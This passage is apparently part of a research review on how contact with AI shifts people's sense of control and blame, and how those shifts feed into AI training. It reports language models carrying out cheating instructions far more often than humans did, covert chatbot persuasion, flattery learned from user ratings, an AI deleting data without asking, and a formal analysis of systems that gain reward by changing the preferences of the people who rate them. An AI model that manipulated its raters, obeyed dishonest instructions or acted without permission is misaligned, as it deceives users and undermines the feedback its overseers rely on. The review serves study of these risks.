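| Chose example data for training the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the shares were almost the same among those who did. How people give instructions seems to affect honesty far more than reading a short text against free will does.

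Köbis and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people find it morally uncomfortable to give an explicit order. To program a rule, a participant has to specify that a roll of 2 should become a 6. A participant who turns a dial toward profit gets the same result without spelling out a lie. The experiments do not establish that participants felt less responsible when they used the dial. The researchers asked about many moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Some participants may also have taken the dial as a sign that the experimenters considered maximizing profit legitimate.

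A vague instruction might make cheating easier whether it is given to an AI or a human. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and people were not significantly more likely to ask an AI to cheat than to ask a human. In a later study of tax reporting, people intended an AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

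Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the four language models tested carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice game. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these figures may not apply to current systems. But they show that delegation can increase dishonesty even if people's views of responsibility stay the same, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human assistant would refuse.

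### How people share out blame between a person and an AI

In four studies with about 1,800 people, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human, rather than using the AI as a scapegoat. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The text didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake.

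Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100. The ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the human's partner was an AI rather than another human. In the fourth study, for example, participants judging someone else gave average ratings of 64 with an AI partner and 55 with a human one. When participants imagined being the human themselves, the averages were 56 and 45. They accepted more responsibility with an AI partner even though people usually prefer to blame others for their mistakes.

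However, most of the sliders had the human at one end and the partner at the other, so they measured shares of responsibility and not amounts. Suppose someone would give each of two human partners 6 out of 10 for blame, which puts the slider at 50. With an AI partner, the same person might give the human 4 and the AI 2. The slider would then be at:

4 / (4 + 2) = 67%

The human's share of the total blame has risen, but their own blame has fallen from 6 to 4. The first study used a slider from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which is closer to an absolute measure, and found the smallest effect (d = 0.24). The researchers did not preregister any of the studies.

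They attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People think an AI follows the limits its makers and employers set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect, but participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and on similar sliders, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Perceived mind did not explain the effect, which counts against the assumption that exposure to AI has to change how people see minds before it can change whom they blame.

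The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. But people do not always blame the machine less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made an error, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

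Nguyen and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a voice-cloning scam or the loss of business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that provided it, and the AI itself. Among those who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

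American law does not let jurors assign fault to an AI, because an AI cannot be a defendant or pay damages. The researchers therefore told the jurors that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had first divided the fault the same way, giving the AI 15%, but they handled that 15% differently the second time.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
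|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterward | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror transferred all of the AI's fault to the company. The second kept everyone else's fault in the same proportions. The third blamed the victim and the user more than before, and the company less. If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced the payment by the victim's share of the fault, the third juror's change would cost the victim $15,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

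Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 verdicts, and in 71 of these (73%), some of that fault went to the victim or the user when jurors divided it again without the AI. But that count includes jurors who, like the second juror, only rescaled the other shares. The victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 cases (27%). There was also no control group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so it is hard to tell how many jurors would have changed their answers anyway.

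Jurors who saw more mind in the AI systems they used were not clearly more likely to blame AI. The correlations were 0.12 for perceived agency and 0.11 for perceived experience, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Jurors blamed the AI more often in cases where the company had also helped cause the harm (37% to 40% of verdicts) than in the others (10% to 16%). They may have been responding to what had gone wrong with the product and using "the AI" as shorthand for it.

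### Control, free will and blame measured separately

No study here measured all three outcomes, so the evidence that they can change independently comes mostly from comparing different experiments.

| Study | Feeling of control | Belief in free will | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | Lower with an AI recruiter | Lower right after the interview | Not measured |
| Naito and Shirado | Not measured | Unrelated to people's choices | Not measured |
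| Ciardo and colleagues | Lower with a robot or human partner | Not measured | Not measured |
| Beacock and colleagues | Greater general capability | Not measured | Not measured |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Larger share for a human with an AI partner |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Some fault for the AI from about a third of jurors |

The recruiter studies are the only ones in the table in which the feeling of control and belief in free will both fell. In the second study with the driving game, the feeling of control fell but belief in free will did not. This may be partly because Gabbiadini and colleagues asked people about their own free will, which a frustrating interview could easily affect, whereas participants in the driving study were asked about free will in general.

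People's judgments of control and blame seem to differ because they use different standards for each. The players in the balloon game reported how an action had felt. People who divide up responsibility for a bad loan also consider who was supposed to check it and who could have stopped it. A bank employee may feel that the software made the decision and still think she should have read the file.

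But the participants who accepted more responsibility only imagined working with an AI. Someone who has spent months approving an AI's recommendations might feel so little control that she no longer considers herself responsible for the mistakes. The balloon game doesn't show whether this happens either, because its players lost only points and did not harm anyone.

An experiment could test both by having people review loan applications for a week with either an AI or a human partner. Participants would then learn that they and their partner had wrongly rejected an applicant. They would rate their control and score their own blame and their partner's separately, so that blaming one didn't have to mean excusing the other. They could also give up part of their pay to compensate the applicant. Some weeks later, a different research team would ask them about free will without mentioning the loans.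 If people with an AI partner felt less control than those with a human partner but gave up just as much pay, working with AI would have changed their sense of control without making them less willing to take responsibility.

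## Whether short-term shifts become lasting changes in values

Contact with AI can change people's answers for minutes, days or weeks, but no trial has yet shown a lasting change in how people judge one another's minds or responsibility. The longest records cover years and come from research on religion, which has declined faster in countries with many industrial robots. But these records concern factory robots and programming jobs, and other differences between countries could explain the pattern.

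### When a small effect adds up

For a laboratory effect to matter to a society, it has to survive after the session ends, add up over repeated exposure, and spread to other people and to institutions such as schools and courts. A simple model shows how survival and repetition work together. Suppose that each week of exposure shifts people's answers by an amount a, and that a share r of the earlier shift remains a week later:

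this week's shift = a + r × last week's shift

If the exposure continues, the shift grows until each week's addition only replaces what fades. It then settles at:

a / (1 − r)

The table uses a weekly effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

| Share remaining after a week (r) | Shift after 8 weeks | Where it settles | Left 4 weeks after exposure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
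| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

If none of the shift from a week of exposure to AI remains a week later, the shift after years of exposure is no larger than after the first week. If 80% carries over from each week to the next, the total shift levels off at five times the weekly effect. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would turn an even split of opinion into roughly 60 to 40.

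People also influence one another. If everyone picks up a tenth of the average shift from those around them each week, a shift that would have leveled off at 0.25 levels off at 0.50 instead. Institutions can make a change last longer, because a law or school curriculum stays in place after the mood that produced it has passed.

Estimates of how much remains vary widely. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with one of three commercial chatbots that acted as neutral thinking partners. Afterward, they gave more weight to personal interests than a control group did, mainly to self-enhancement values such as success and power (d = 0.37 to 0.51). By the next phase of the study, the difference was close to zero. This unusually direct evidence about values suggests that r can be near zero.

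Effects on political opinions seem to last longer. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. But the free-will experiments suggest that a follow-up survey can overestimate how long an effect lasts if participants connect the survey with the earlier session.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

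In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of repeated persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot app, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' opinions of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

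The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Fading may explain part of this gap, because participants gave their opinions right after the open conversation but often days or weeks after the last covert argument. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

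Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time, but participants had little exposure to the chatbot's arguments. On average, the chatbot argued its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per participant, and more than half of participants had no such conversations. The experiment mainly shows how rarely a particular political subject comes up when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, and provides less evidence about what would happen if they heard the same argument every day.

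The result fits Tadepalli's (2026) broader argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world.

An earlier pilot by Velez and colleagues gives a rough estimate of r. For about a week, the chatbot told some participants that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. Attitudes in the two groups differed by 0.173 standard deviations at the time, 0.101 three weeks later and 0.027 after about nine weeks. If the effect faded at a constant rate, the share remaining each week was:

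Over three weeks: (0.101 / 0.173)^(1/3) ≈ 0.84

Over nine weeks: (0.027 / 0.173)^(1/9) ≈ 0.81

If opinions about basic income fade at a similar rate, a shift of 0.034 after eight weeks implies a weekly effect of about 0.008 and a ceiling of about 0.04, however long the persuasion continues. The true ceiling could be somewhat higher, because changes to the app increased mentions of basic income in the last three weeks. The estimate of r is also uncertain, because the nine-week figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

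This upper limit is so low mainly because the subject seldom came up. But a chatbot can be warm or excuse the user in every conversation, so these behaviors have far more chances to influence people.

### Trials of daily chatbot use

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested a trait of this kind. They adjusted the internal activity of an open language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme its replies included jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experiences, and at the other they were cold and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

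Afterward, compared with people who had used the colder versions, people who had used the warmer ones gave ratings 11 points higher (out of 100) for whether AI seems conscious and 5 points higher for whether it actually is conscious and can feel. Most participants still thought AI is not truly conscious. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show whether using an ordinary chatbot strengthens or weakens these beliefs. National surveys have found almost no change in the share of people who think sentient AI exists.

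In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their belief that AI is actually conscious (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change what people believe about AI in general. But the people in this trial seem to have answered a month after their only conversation, while the daily users answered just after their last one. A single conversation may have changed people's beliefs for a few days before the effect wore off. The daily users answered these questions only once, at the end of the month, so the results don't show how long the change in their beliefs lasted.

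The trial also suggests that the weekly effect a may not stay constant. In the first session, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who had used the warmer versions were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. Someone could therefore have more conversations while responding less to each one.

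Studies differ on how quickly people form a view of a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants decided within a week whether their chatbot was more a friend or a tool, and their view then stayed stable. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, followed 110 people who already had AI companions and gave them a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companion.

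Neither finding concerns how people see other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) came closer by asking participants about their relationships. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure that includes whether people feel they belong in their community), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. About 78 people per group completed the trial, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

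Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), and they usually thought the effect was good. But they scored no differently from other Replika users on a separate measure of social health. There was a similar, weaker correlation (0.33) between how humanlike people found word games and how much they said the games had affected their relationships, so some participants may simply have given high ratings to everything.

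The trial did not ask participants to rate other people's minds or decide how much to blame them. Researchers at Google DeepMind say the effects of long-term use on people's self-perception and relationships are largely unexamined (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). In their study, they attribute several changes in how people interact with AI mainly to repeated exposure rather than to the chatbot adapting to its user.

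A trial at the University of Oxford is meant to fill part of this gap. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes the trial, which runs from January to December 2026 and will follow people for several months and compare different kinds of chatbot use. The researchers want to know whether long use changes how people see others, what they expect of them, and how willing they are to help or harm them. For example, other people might seem less capable next to a knowledgeable machine, or users might come to prefer the company of someone who always tries to please them. The researchers will also examine whether chatbots with female voices reinforce stereotypes about women.

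As of early December 2026, the researchers did not appear to have published any results. The project's stated objectives do not include judgments of responsibility, so even a clear result would not test that part of the argument.

### Automation and religion

Researchers have used surveys to study changes over several years. The psychologist Joshua Jackson, who led the work on robots and prejudice, and his colleagues think that automation weakens religion. People turn to religion partly for practical help, such as a cure or a good harvest, and may rely on it less when machines seem able to provide that help. *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that tested this idea.

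| Where | People | Measure of exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | About 2 million | Number of industrial robots | Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade where robots were common, and hardly changed where they were rare |
| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Over 1 million | Growth in the number of industrial robots | Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in high-growth areas, with no significant change in low-growth areas |
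| New Zealand, 2009–2020 | 69,021 | Importance of programming in a person's job | People whose jobs involved more programming were less likely to believe in God |
| A food manufacturer in Indonesia | 238 | How often workers had dealt with AI in the past week | Those who had done so more often reported less religiosity a week later (correlation of −0.24) |
| An experiment | 1,371 | Reading about advances in AI or in other sciences | Reading about AI did less to strengthen religious conviction, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale |

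Religion is connected to folk psychology, though distinct from it. Many believers think of God as a mind that judges what people do, and Capraro expects belief in a soul to protect people from seeing themselves as language models.

Wealth is the most obvious rival explanation. Rich countries can afford more robots, and one theory holds that people need religion less when their lives are secure. Jackson and colleagues controlled for income per person, population, mobile phones, access to electricity, and attitudes toward issues like divorce and abortion. They report that the result held when they allowed each factor to affect the speed of religious decline, so differences in wealth alone are unlikely to explain it.

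Education is harder to rule out because the main analyses of countries and US metropolitan areas do not control for it. A country that sends more young people to university might also install more robots and become less religious.

The New Zealand study is stronger on this point because it followed the same people for years and accounted for their exposure to science at work and, in further analyses, their education. But it used programming as a stand-in for AI, and a web developer in 2012 might never have worked with AI. When the study compared people with themselves as their jobs changed, the link between programming and disbelief was statistically significant, but only about a quarter as strong as when it compared different people. Much of the overall difference may therefore come from less religious people choosing programming jobs.

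In the Indonesian study's first survey, workers reported how devout they were in general. In the second, they reported how important religion had been to them over the past week and how often they had prayed or attended services. Because the questions differed, the researchers could not tell whether anyone had become less religious. Workers who were less religious to begin with may also have taken to AI more readily. Jackson and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for the first survey's answers, which weakened the association but did not eliminate it.

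Random assignment in the experiment controls for wealth and education, but the ratings can't show whether reading about AI weakened anyone's faith. Participants rated how far each text strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. An article about photosynthesis might inspire a religious reader more than one about ChatGPT, even if neither weakens the reader's faith. The experiment had no group that read about something else, and it did not test whether the difference lasted.

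Even if automation reduces religiosity by 3% per decade, the drop over eight weeks would be about 0.05%, far too small for a trial like the one on basic income to detect. Null results from short trials therefore cannot rule out slow cultural change. Long-running surveys can show such a change, but its cause is hard to identify from them, and the surveys discussed here ended before ChatGPT appeared.

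### What chatbots teach about minds

Chatbots may also spread a particular view of which things have minds. Developers often train them not to claim consciousness or feelings, and this safety training seems to affect their answers about the minds of many other things. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, gave three small language models a questionnaire about the minds of chatbots, other technology, animals, and natural things such as the ocean. To imitate models without safety training, they then removed the pattern of internal activity that makes each model refuse harmful requests, and asked the questions again.

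On a scale from 0 to 10, the altered models rated the minds of chatbots 2.3 points higher, other technology 2.1, natural things 2.3 and animals 1.6. They were also much more likely to express belief in God. Before the change, the models had rated all four groups lower than 500 Americans did on average. The models' ability to work out what people in a story know or believe did not change significantly.

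Removing a model's tendency to refuse might also make it agree more readily with whatever a question suggests. This explanation fits the 0.7-point rise in its ratings of human minds, which increased too. Kim and colleagues' second piece of evidence avoids this problem. In one model, the internal patterns for safety and for attributing minds were almost unrelated before the developers trained it to follow instructions, and partly opposed afterward. However, that training teaches a model much more than safety, and all three models are far smaller than the chatbots most people use.

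If larger chatbots behave the same way, a company that only wants its chatbot to stop claiming feelings could end up giving users a more skeptical view of animals' feelings. Kim and colleagues did not test whether users adopt the models' views, and no one else seems to have done so.

Research on persuasion gives some reason to think that short-term shifts might become lasting changes in values. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than those who thought they were talking to a person. They saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI's position was fixed. Someone who would challenge a friend for saying that fish can't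 suffer might therefore not challenge a chatbot that said the same thing.

On the other hand, such remarks would usually be brief, and brief remarks about basic income had little effect. The social media pilot suggests that the effects of claims about expert opinion could last longer. Eight weeks later, participants who had heard the favorable account still agreed less (by about 0.1 standard deviations) that scientists consider social media harmful. Their support for banning children under 16 from social media never differed significantly from the other group's. The pilot was not preregistered, and differences between single questions can arise by chance. But if the pattern is real, a chatbot that casts doubt on animal suffering could change what users think scientists believe about it without changing how much they care about suffering.

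## How changed judgments enter the training of AI systems

If people came to judge wrongdoing a little more leniently, a chatbot trained on their ratings would mostly give the same answers, because training would favor a different answer only on questions that had divided raters almost evenly. The danger is greater when developers train a system on the reactions of the people it talks to, because the system can then score better by changing what they approve of. Researchers have produced manipulative chatbots by training them on simulated users, but no one seems to have shown that a deployed chatbot changes people's judgments because doing so raises its ratings.

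### Whose judgments of blame count

Raters who compare a chatbot's replies to the man who told his friend's secret are judging questions of blame and apology. His friend might ask the chatbot whether to forgive him or stop speaking to him, which is a question about punishment. In both cases, which reply a rater prefers depends partly on what the rater thinks people can control and what they deserve.

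Users who click a thumbs-up button are often rating advice about their own conflicts, while paid raters judge advice about strangers' conflicts. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people discussing their own conflicts rated flattering replies higher, although these replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A company that trains its AI on users' reactions may therefore train it to a more lenient standard than a company that relies on paid raters.

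That leniency may not extend to the other people a user describes. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In some of them, Claude gave firm verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". If users reward such verdicts, a chatbot could learn to excuse the user and condemn the absent person.

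### From votes to a reward

Developers usually turn comparisons between replies into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the choice formula from earlier with two options and β set to 1. A reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB. The chance that a rater prefers A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. During training, the developers adjust the scores until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

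Suppose A holds the man responsible and B excuses him. Raters' leanings between the two follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and raters choose A if their leaning is above zero. If the average leaning is 0.2 standard deviations above zero, 57.9% choose A. If everyone then shifts by 0.3 standard deviations toward excusing him, the average falls to 0.1 below zero and 46.0% choose A. The table compares this case with one in which raters strongly favored A at the start.

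| | Support for A before | Reward gap before | Support for A after | Reward gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters nearly divided | 57.9% | 0.32 | 46.0% | −0.16 |
| Raters mostly agreed | 84.1% | 1.67 | 75.8% | 1.14 |

In the first case, the gap changes sign, so training now favors the excusing reply. In the second, the same shift only weakens the preference for A. A shift of 0.3 reverses the result only if support for A began between 50% and about 62%. A shift of 0.034, the effect that Velez and colleagues found for covert persuasion about basic income, would reverse it only if support began between 50% and about 51.4%.

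Old ratings slow the change further. If half of the ratings date from before the shift and half from after it, overall support in the nearly divided case is about 52%, and the reward gap is still slightly positive at 0.08. The formula doesn't use the dates of the ratings, so it treats a change in judgment over time as disagreement within a single group.

But raters' scores may be only part of what a chatbot learns from. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Suppose another signal scores the excusing reply 1.40 higher. In the case where raters mostly agreed, the combined gap would go from 0.27 in favor of holding the man responsible to 0.26 in favor of excusing him. If the combined signals are nearly balanced, a small shift can therefore reverse the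 outcome even when a clear majority of raters agree.

### A target in writing

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with it. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including sample replies and rankings of possible replies. A sentence in the constitution can therefore affect many comparisons that human raters would otherwise have made.

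Anthropic's first substantive constitution, from 2023, was a set of short rules that drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), many of these rules directly specified which kind of reply the model should choose. The new constitution, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, favors broad values such as wisdom and virtue. As Abiri notes in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), its 79 pages explain why Claude should behave in certain ways, in the hope that a model that understands reasons will handle new situations better than one trained to follow rules.

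Broad values leave more room for folk psychology. Anthropic wants Claude to be frank, to care about users, and to treat them as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", which is usually called respecting their autonomy. For the man with the guilty conscience, frankness might favor the reply that holds him responsible, care might favor the reply that excuses him, and respect for autonomy might mean letting him judge for himself. Claude has to weigh these values against one another, and it learned what words like "care" and "autonomy" mean largely from human writing.

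Dignity raises the same problem. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses its own constitution, closely inspired by Claude's, to define which values to protect in the text a model first learns from. Its clause on human dignity rules out "degrading comparisons of persons to objects or animals". Today a reader might apply that to a sentence calling people biological computers. If such comparisons became ordinary and nobody found them degrading, the same clause would cover fewer sentences.

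A constitution changes only when its authors revise it, whereas ratings can follow public opinion gradually, because companies can keep collecting them from whoever is using or testing the product. Anthropic published its two constitutions in May 2023 and January 2026, so public thinking about blame could have shifted gradually for more than two and a half years without changing the text. The 2026 version replaced a list of rules with an essay all at once, and the reason Anthropic gave was that models generalize better from explanations, not that public values had changed.

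The next revision could take less time. Anthropic calls the constitution "a living document" and also issues more specific guidelines, which it can change sooner. Abiri stresses that such commitments are voluntary. He gives the example of OpenAI, which insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI and then announced personalized ads.

When the training target is a written document, AI can also influence later AI systems more directly. Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for feedback on its constitution, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses a constitution that humans and several AI agents wrote together. If those systems favored a particular view of responsibility, that view could enter the documents without first changing public opinion. The human writers also work with AI far more than most people do, so any effect of exposure might appear in them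 earlier.

### A target for one person

A personalized assistant adapts to one user, so thousands of other people's preferences don't outweigh that user's change of mind. If the man with the secret starts to prefer replies that excuse him, his preference will hardly affect a reward model shared by all users. But an assistant that remembers his reactions could start excusing him even if nearly everyone else would still hold him responsible. OpenAI reports that a chatbot's memory of the user sometimes makes flattery worse, though the company has no evidence that this happens broadly.

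Personalization could also hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it in steps:

new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × user's present values

A small λ means that the assistant is slow to notice when the user changes. Its behavior meanwhile pulls the user toward the picture it has:

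pull on the user = α × (assistant's picture − user's present values)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence. If the assistant's information about the user's values is out of date, it moves the user back toward values they have started to give up.

The size of this effect follows from the equations if social norms change at a steady speed v, the user learns from them at a rate w, and we ignore friends and random changes of mind. The user then trails behind the norms by:

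lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v / w. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the lag is three times as long. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger *value lock-in*. They also describe "trust traps", in which people keep relying heavily on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both have lost touch with the society around them.

These results come from equations and simulated people, and nobody has measured α for a real assistant. The model also assumes that people do better when their values fit current conditions, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary. If society were drifting toward a careless view of blame, an assistant that resisted that change might benefit its user.

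Developers are beginning to test whether assistants can keep track of changes in their users' preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates people whose preferences change after events such as a new career, with two to five related preferences changing together. It uses 83,024 ratings collected from real people over time to make the simulations realistic. However, an assistant that is good at noticing when a new job has changed someone's habits could still miss a change that it caused itself.

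### When the system can change the person who scores it

Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with a single, fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that preferences change with age, mood and circumstances, and that people often form them only when asked. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even when the odds are identical. Collecting ratings may therefore influence the preferences that developers are trying to measure.

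Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what goes wrong when a system trained on the fixed-preference assumption can influence people. The usual framework for such problems is a Markov decision process, which describes the state of the world, the actions available, how each action changes the state, and the reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*. In their version, the situation includes the person's state of mind, written θ, as well as the state of the world, s. An action a can change both:

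(s, θ) and a → (s′, θ′)

The person's state of mind, θ, determines the reward function, so the same reply can earn a different score after the AI has influenced the person. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because methods that learn from people's choices rarely separate the three.

Suppose the man talks to a chatbot about his behavior in three periods and rates its response each time. If the chatbot holds him responsible, he rates it 6 each time and doesn't change. If it excuses him, he rates it only 2 the first time, because he thinks he deserves criticism, but being excused changes him, and he rates it 10 in the next two periods. Excusing him is better by the ratings he gives at the time, with a total of 22 against 18. It is worse if his original views are used to rate all three periods, with a total of 6 against 18.

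| Who scores all three periods | Always hold him responsible | Always excuse him |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he is in each period | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 |
| The man as he was at the start | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| The man as he is at the end | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

A chatbot trained to maximize a user's approval at each moment would excuse him. It accepts a poor score in the first period in return for a user who is easier to please later. He would be dismayed by this at the start and delighted by it at the end.

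The better choice also depends on the number of periods. Over n periods, judged moment by moment, holding him responsible earns 6n and excusing him earns 10n − 8. With one period the chatbot should hold him responsible, with two the totals are equal, and with three or more it should excuse him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot change back. If the changed person gives higher scores in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

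We can't tell from the numbers whether that would be wrong. In another version of the story, the man starts out hating criticism and the chatbot urges him to apologize. He rates this 2 at first, but he gradually comes to value honest criticism and rates it 10. The arithmetic is the same, yet many people would call the second chatbot a good friend. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our view of the influence without changing the mathematics.

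### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment an AI should serve when a person can change. We need two more numbers to apply all eight to the man with the secret. Suppose he would rate a chatbot that stays out of the matter at 5 per period, whether before or after changing, and that once changed, he would rate being held responsible at only 1.

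| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Excuse him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Excuse him | Ignores any objection the person had before the AI changed them |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Hold him responsible | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
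| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Hold him responsible | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Hold him responsible | May allow little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later | Hold him responsible | Makes the AI less capable and permits influence that pays off at once |
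| Privileged reward | One version of the person that someone has declared correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Stay out of it | Often permits only inaction |

If a system is trained on the person's initial judgment, it gains nothing by making him easier to please. But if the man already liked being excused when the developers learned his preferences, the chatbot would go on excusing him, even if he later began to have doubts. Using the initial judgment can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. The natural shifts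 reward fails in the same case, because without the assistant Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet. The privileged reward also fails if the Derek whose judgment is declared correct is the one with the ambition.

Ignoring the future doesn't solve the problem either. A sensational headline earns a click now but makes the reader more cynical later, and a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it because it counts only the click. A longer view would help here, because the system would learn that such headlines drive readers away. But in the example of the man with the secret, a longer view gives the system a reason to change him.

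ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"), which Carroll and colleagues devised, allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no AI involved. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that cannot be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. Staying out of the matter scores 15 with both versions of the man. Holding him responsible scores 18 with the original and 3 with the changed one, while excusing him scores 6 and 30. Each option falls below 15 for one version, as does any mixture of the two, so the chatbot must not offer an opinion. Such a cautious rule would protect the man from manipulation but leave him without the advice he asked for.

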